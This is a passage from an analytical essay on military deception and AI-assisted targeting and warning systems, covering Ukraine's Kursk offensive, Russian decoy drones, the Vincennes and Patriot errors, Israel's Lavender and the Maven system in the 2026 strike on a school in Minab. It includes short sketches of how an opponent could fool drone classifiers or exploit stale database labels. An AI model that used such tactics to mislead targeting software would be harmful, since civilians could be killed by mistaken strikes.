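According to Ryan and Singer, before its offensive into the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024, Ukraine deliberately reinforced the false belief, among both the Russians and its own allies, that it could not attack on a large scale. Russian commanders already had reason to think so, because Ukraine's counteroffensive the year before had failed, and it was short of troops and losing ground in the east. Bloomberg reported at the time that Russia's top general had dismissed intelligence warnings of Ukrainian troops gathering near the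 border.

It is generally easier to preserve an opponent's belief than to change it, a principle Ryan and Singer take from a set of maxims in a 1981 CIA research project. This fits the drone experiment, in which people almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed with them. Ukraine could let the Russians keep their existing expectations, so it did not have to fake an army somewhere else.

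Russia uses the other kind of deception when it sends dozens of decoy drones into Ukraine almost every night to overload the air defences. Suppose that 60 armed drones and 40 decoys arrive together, and that the defenders have 50 interceptors that never miss. If the defenders can't tell the drones apart, they hit 30 armed drones on average, and the other 30 get through. If software labels each drone correctly 90 percent of the time, it marks 54 armed drones and 4 decoys as armed. The defenders fire all their interceptors at these 58 drones, and about 13 armed drones get through. An attacker who worked this out could put explosives in some drones that look like decoys, and the defenders would ignore most of them.

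In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces used drones to drop loudspeakers behind the Russian lines and played recordings of Ukrainian voices through them to make the Russians think soldiers were there. Dozens of ground robots then attacked elsewhere, with armed drones overhead, and took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the line. The use of robots was also a surprise, so it is hard to tell how much the recordings contributed.

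Loudspeakers playing engine noise could fool the microphones that Blue placed along the southern road. Another of the CIA maxims is that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information, but the victim is more likely to believe the deception if the deceiver controls more of those channels.

Ryan and Singer expect armed forces to target the algorithms that advise commanders as well as the commanders. Most of the examples here concern human victims, though. Ukraine's armed forces supported the research visits. Without Russian records, it is hard to know which deceptions the Russians believed. Failed deceptions are probably missing too, since neither side has much reason to publicise them.

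### Two opposite errors by air defence crews

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system.

The Navy's investigation that year gave a slightly different account. Aegis had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a military code and told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack. The investigators thought stress had led them to distort the data without realising it. If so, the crew misread Aegis rather than distrusted it. Telling them how reliable it was would not have helped much, though a display that clearly marked the aircraft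 as climbing might have.

US Army crews made the opposite error during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Patriot is a missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and its software classifies what the radar detects. On 23 March, it classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an enemy missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, the system again mistook a jet for a missile, this time a US Navy F/A-18, and a Patriot shot it down, killing the pilot.

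The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft's identification equipment was probably not working, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check the software's answer against other information about air traffic. A review by the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software.

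The review also compared the roughly 41,000 sorties coalition aircraft flew with the nine ballistic missiles Iraq fired. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. As with the warnings of rare attacks, a very low error rate was not enough to make an alarm trustworthy.

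A rule that crews should always follow the machine would have helped the airliner in 1988 but would not have saved the two jets in 2003. Both crews needed a quick way to check whether a particular reading was wrong. The Vincennes crew had the necessary data on board but misread it, while the Patriot crew had very little to check the reading against.

### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli military system that uses machine learning to find suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news outlet, published the first detailed account in April 2024, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and at one stage listed up to 37,000 people. They said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike,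 mainly to confirm that the person was male. They also said a sample check had found about 10 percent of the names to be wrong. If that rate applied to a full list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database that helped analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

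Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post, and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and say the wider controversy is beyond their paper's scope.

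The two accounts conflict over how long the checks took, but commanders could have accepted a low level of confidence and also allowed hurried checks. An invented example shows how the two decisions combine:

| Minimum score for listing | People listed | Listed by mistake | Left after checks that catch half the mistakes | Left after checks that catch 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 500 | 250 | 50 |
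| Low | 30,000 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 450 |

In this example, lowering the cutoff score leaves more mistakes on the list even if the checks improve from catching half of them to catching 90 percent. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main decision was therefore the commanders' choice of cutoff, which they made before any analyst looked at a name. Longer checks would still have helped if the analysts had evidence from outside Lavender. The public evidence is not enough to settle how long the checks took, because it comes from anonymous officers and from a military defending its own conduct.

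### Maven in the war against Iran

Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for combining intelligence and managing targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts the total at roughly 13,000 targets in a 38-day campaign. These figures do not show how long anyone spent checking each target, because staff can prepare targets well before a war. However, the Cipher Brief article warns that faster analysis can outpace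 validation.

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon investigated, and Bloomberg described the findings in October 2026 after speaking to more than two dozen current and former officials. Most of that account is available through other news outlets.

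The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that the main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017 and that the grounds had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. Some US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

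The New York Times had reported in June that targeting staff used seven-year-old images that did not show the school, but an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The staff may have used older images than the report suggests, or they may have missed the evidence in the images they had. The remedy depends on which happened, since newer images would not help staff who overlook what is in them.

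Officials gave Bloomberg several other causes. The order for an overwhelming assault left less time to complete the target list, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work to protect civilians. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials also said some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which would be a form of automation bias.

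Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. After the strike, the company built tools to search the intelligence again for reasons to reject a target. Maven may have worked as designed, while the staff believed it included a check that it lacked.

It is still unclear how the software contributed to the choice of target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that humans made the final decisions.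 The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so no official document confirms or rules out a role for AI.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about another American strike, which killed 22 people in Lamerd. The press accounts of its findings connect only the Minab strike with Maven.

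The school operated openly, and the error came from an old label in a database rather than from any attempt to deceive Maven. An opponent could exploit the same weakness by moving a headquarters out of a building the database lists as military and letting civilians move in, or by occupying a building it lists as harmless.

Finding buildings is also a different task from forecasting what a government will do. Maven could help leaders hit 13,000 targets without predicting how Iran would respond. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but nine months after the attack, Iran was still striking US forces in the region and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. As another example of a closed mind, Brenner cites President Trump's certainty that the Iranian government would collapse before it could close the strait. Steven Feldstein, a former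 US official, argued in O'Connor's article that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with military victory.

### What the published cases leave out

Intelligence services usually keep their successful forecasts secret, because publishing one could show an opponent how to evade the next one. Failures are harder to hide when they end in an invasion or a destroyed school. A list of famous cases therefore makes forecasting look worse than it is. Targeting software can also look better than it is, because governments like to announce how many targets they have hit but seldom how many were mistakes.

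The cases don't give an error rate in either situation. If independent investigators examined 50 of the 13,000 Iranian targets, chosen at random, and found two mistakes, they could estimate that between about 60 and 1,800 of the 13,000 were mistaken. That range is wide, but no one could estimate even that much from the Minab strike alone, however thoroughly they studied it.

Secrecy also affects the cases that are public. No RYAN report from November 1983 is available to show how Soviet officers interpreted Able Archer, and parts of the Advisory Board's account remain classified. Officials who speak anonymously about a failure may want to blame the software, another office or the politicians who set the deadline, while a company whose software is under suspicion has a reason to blame the data.

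The analysts' 2019 notes on the school in Minab look clearer in hindsight than they would have at the time, because readers now know which site to look up. In February 2026, the staff had more than 1,000 targets to prepare, and other databases may have contained stray remarks about many of them, including sites that really were military. The investigators could test how clear the warning was by taking 200 other sites from the target list and searching the same unconnected system for notes on each. If only a few sites had notes like those on the school, a routine search would have singled it out for review, but if half of them did, the staff would have needed a way to tell which notes mattered.
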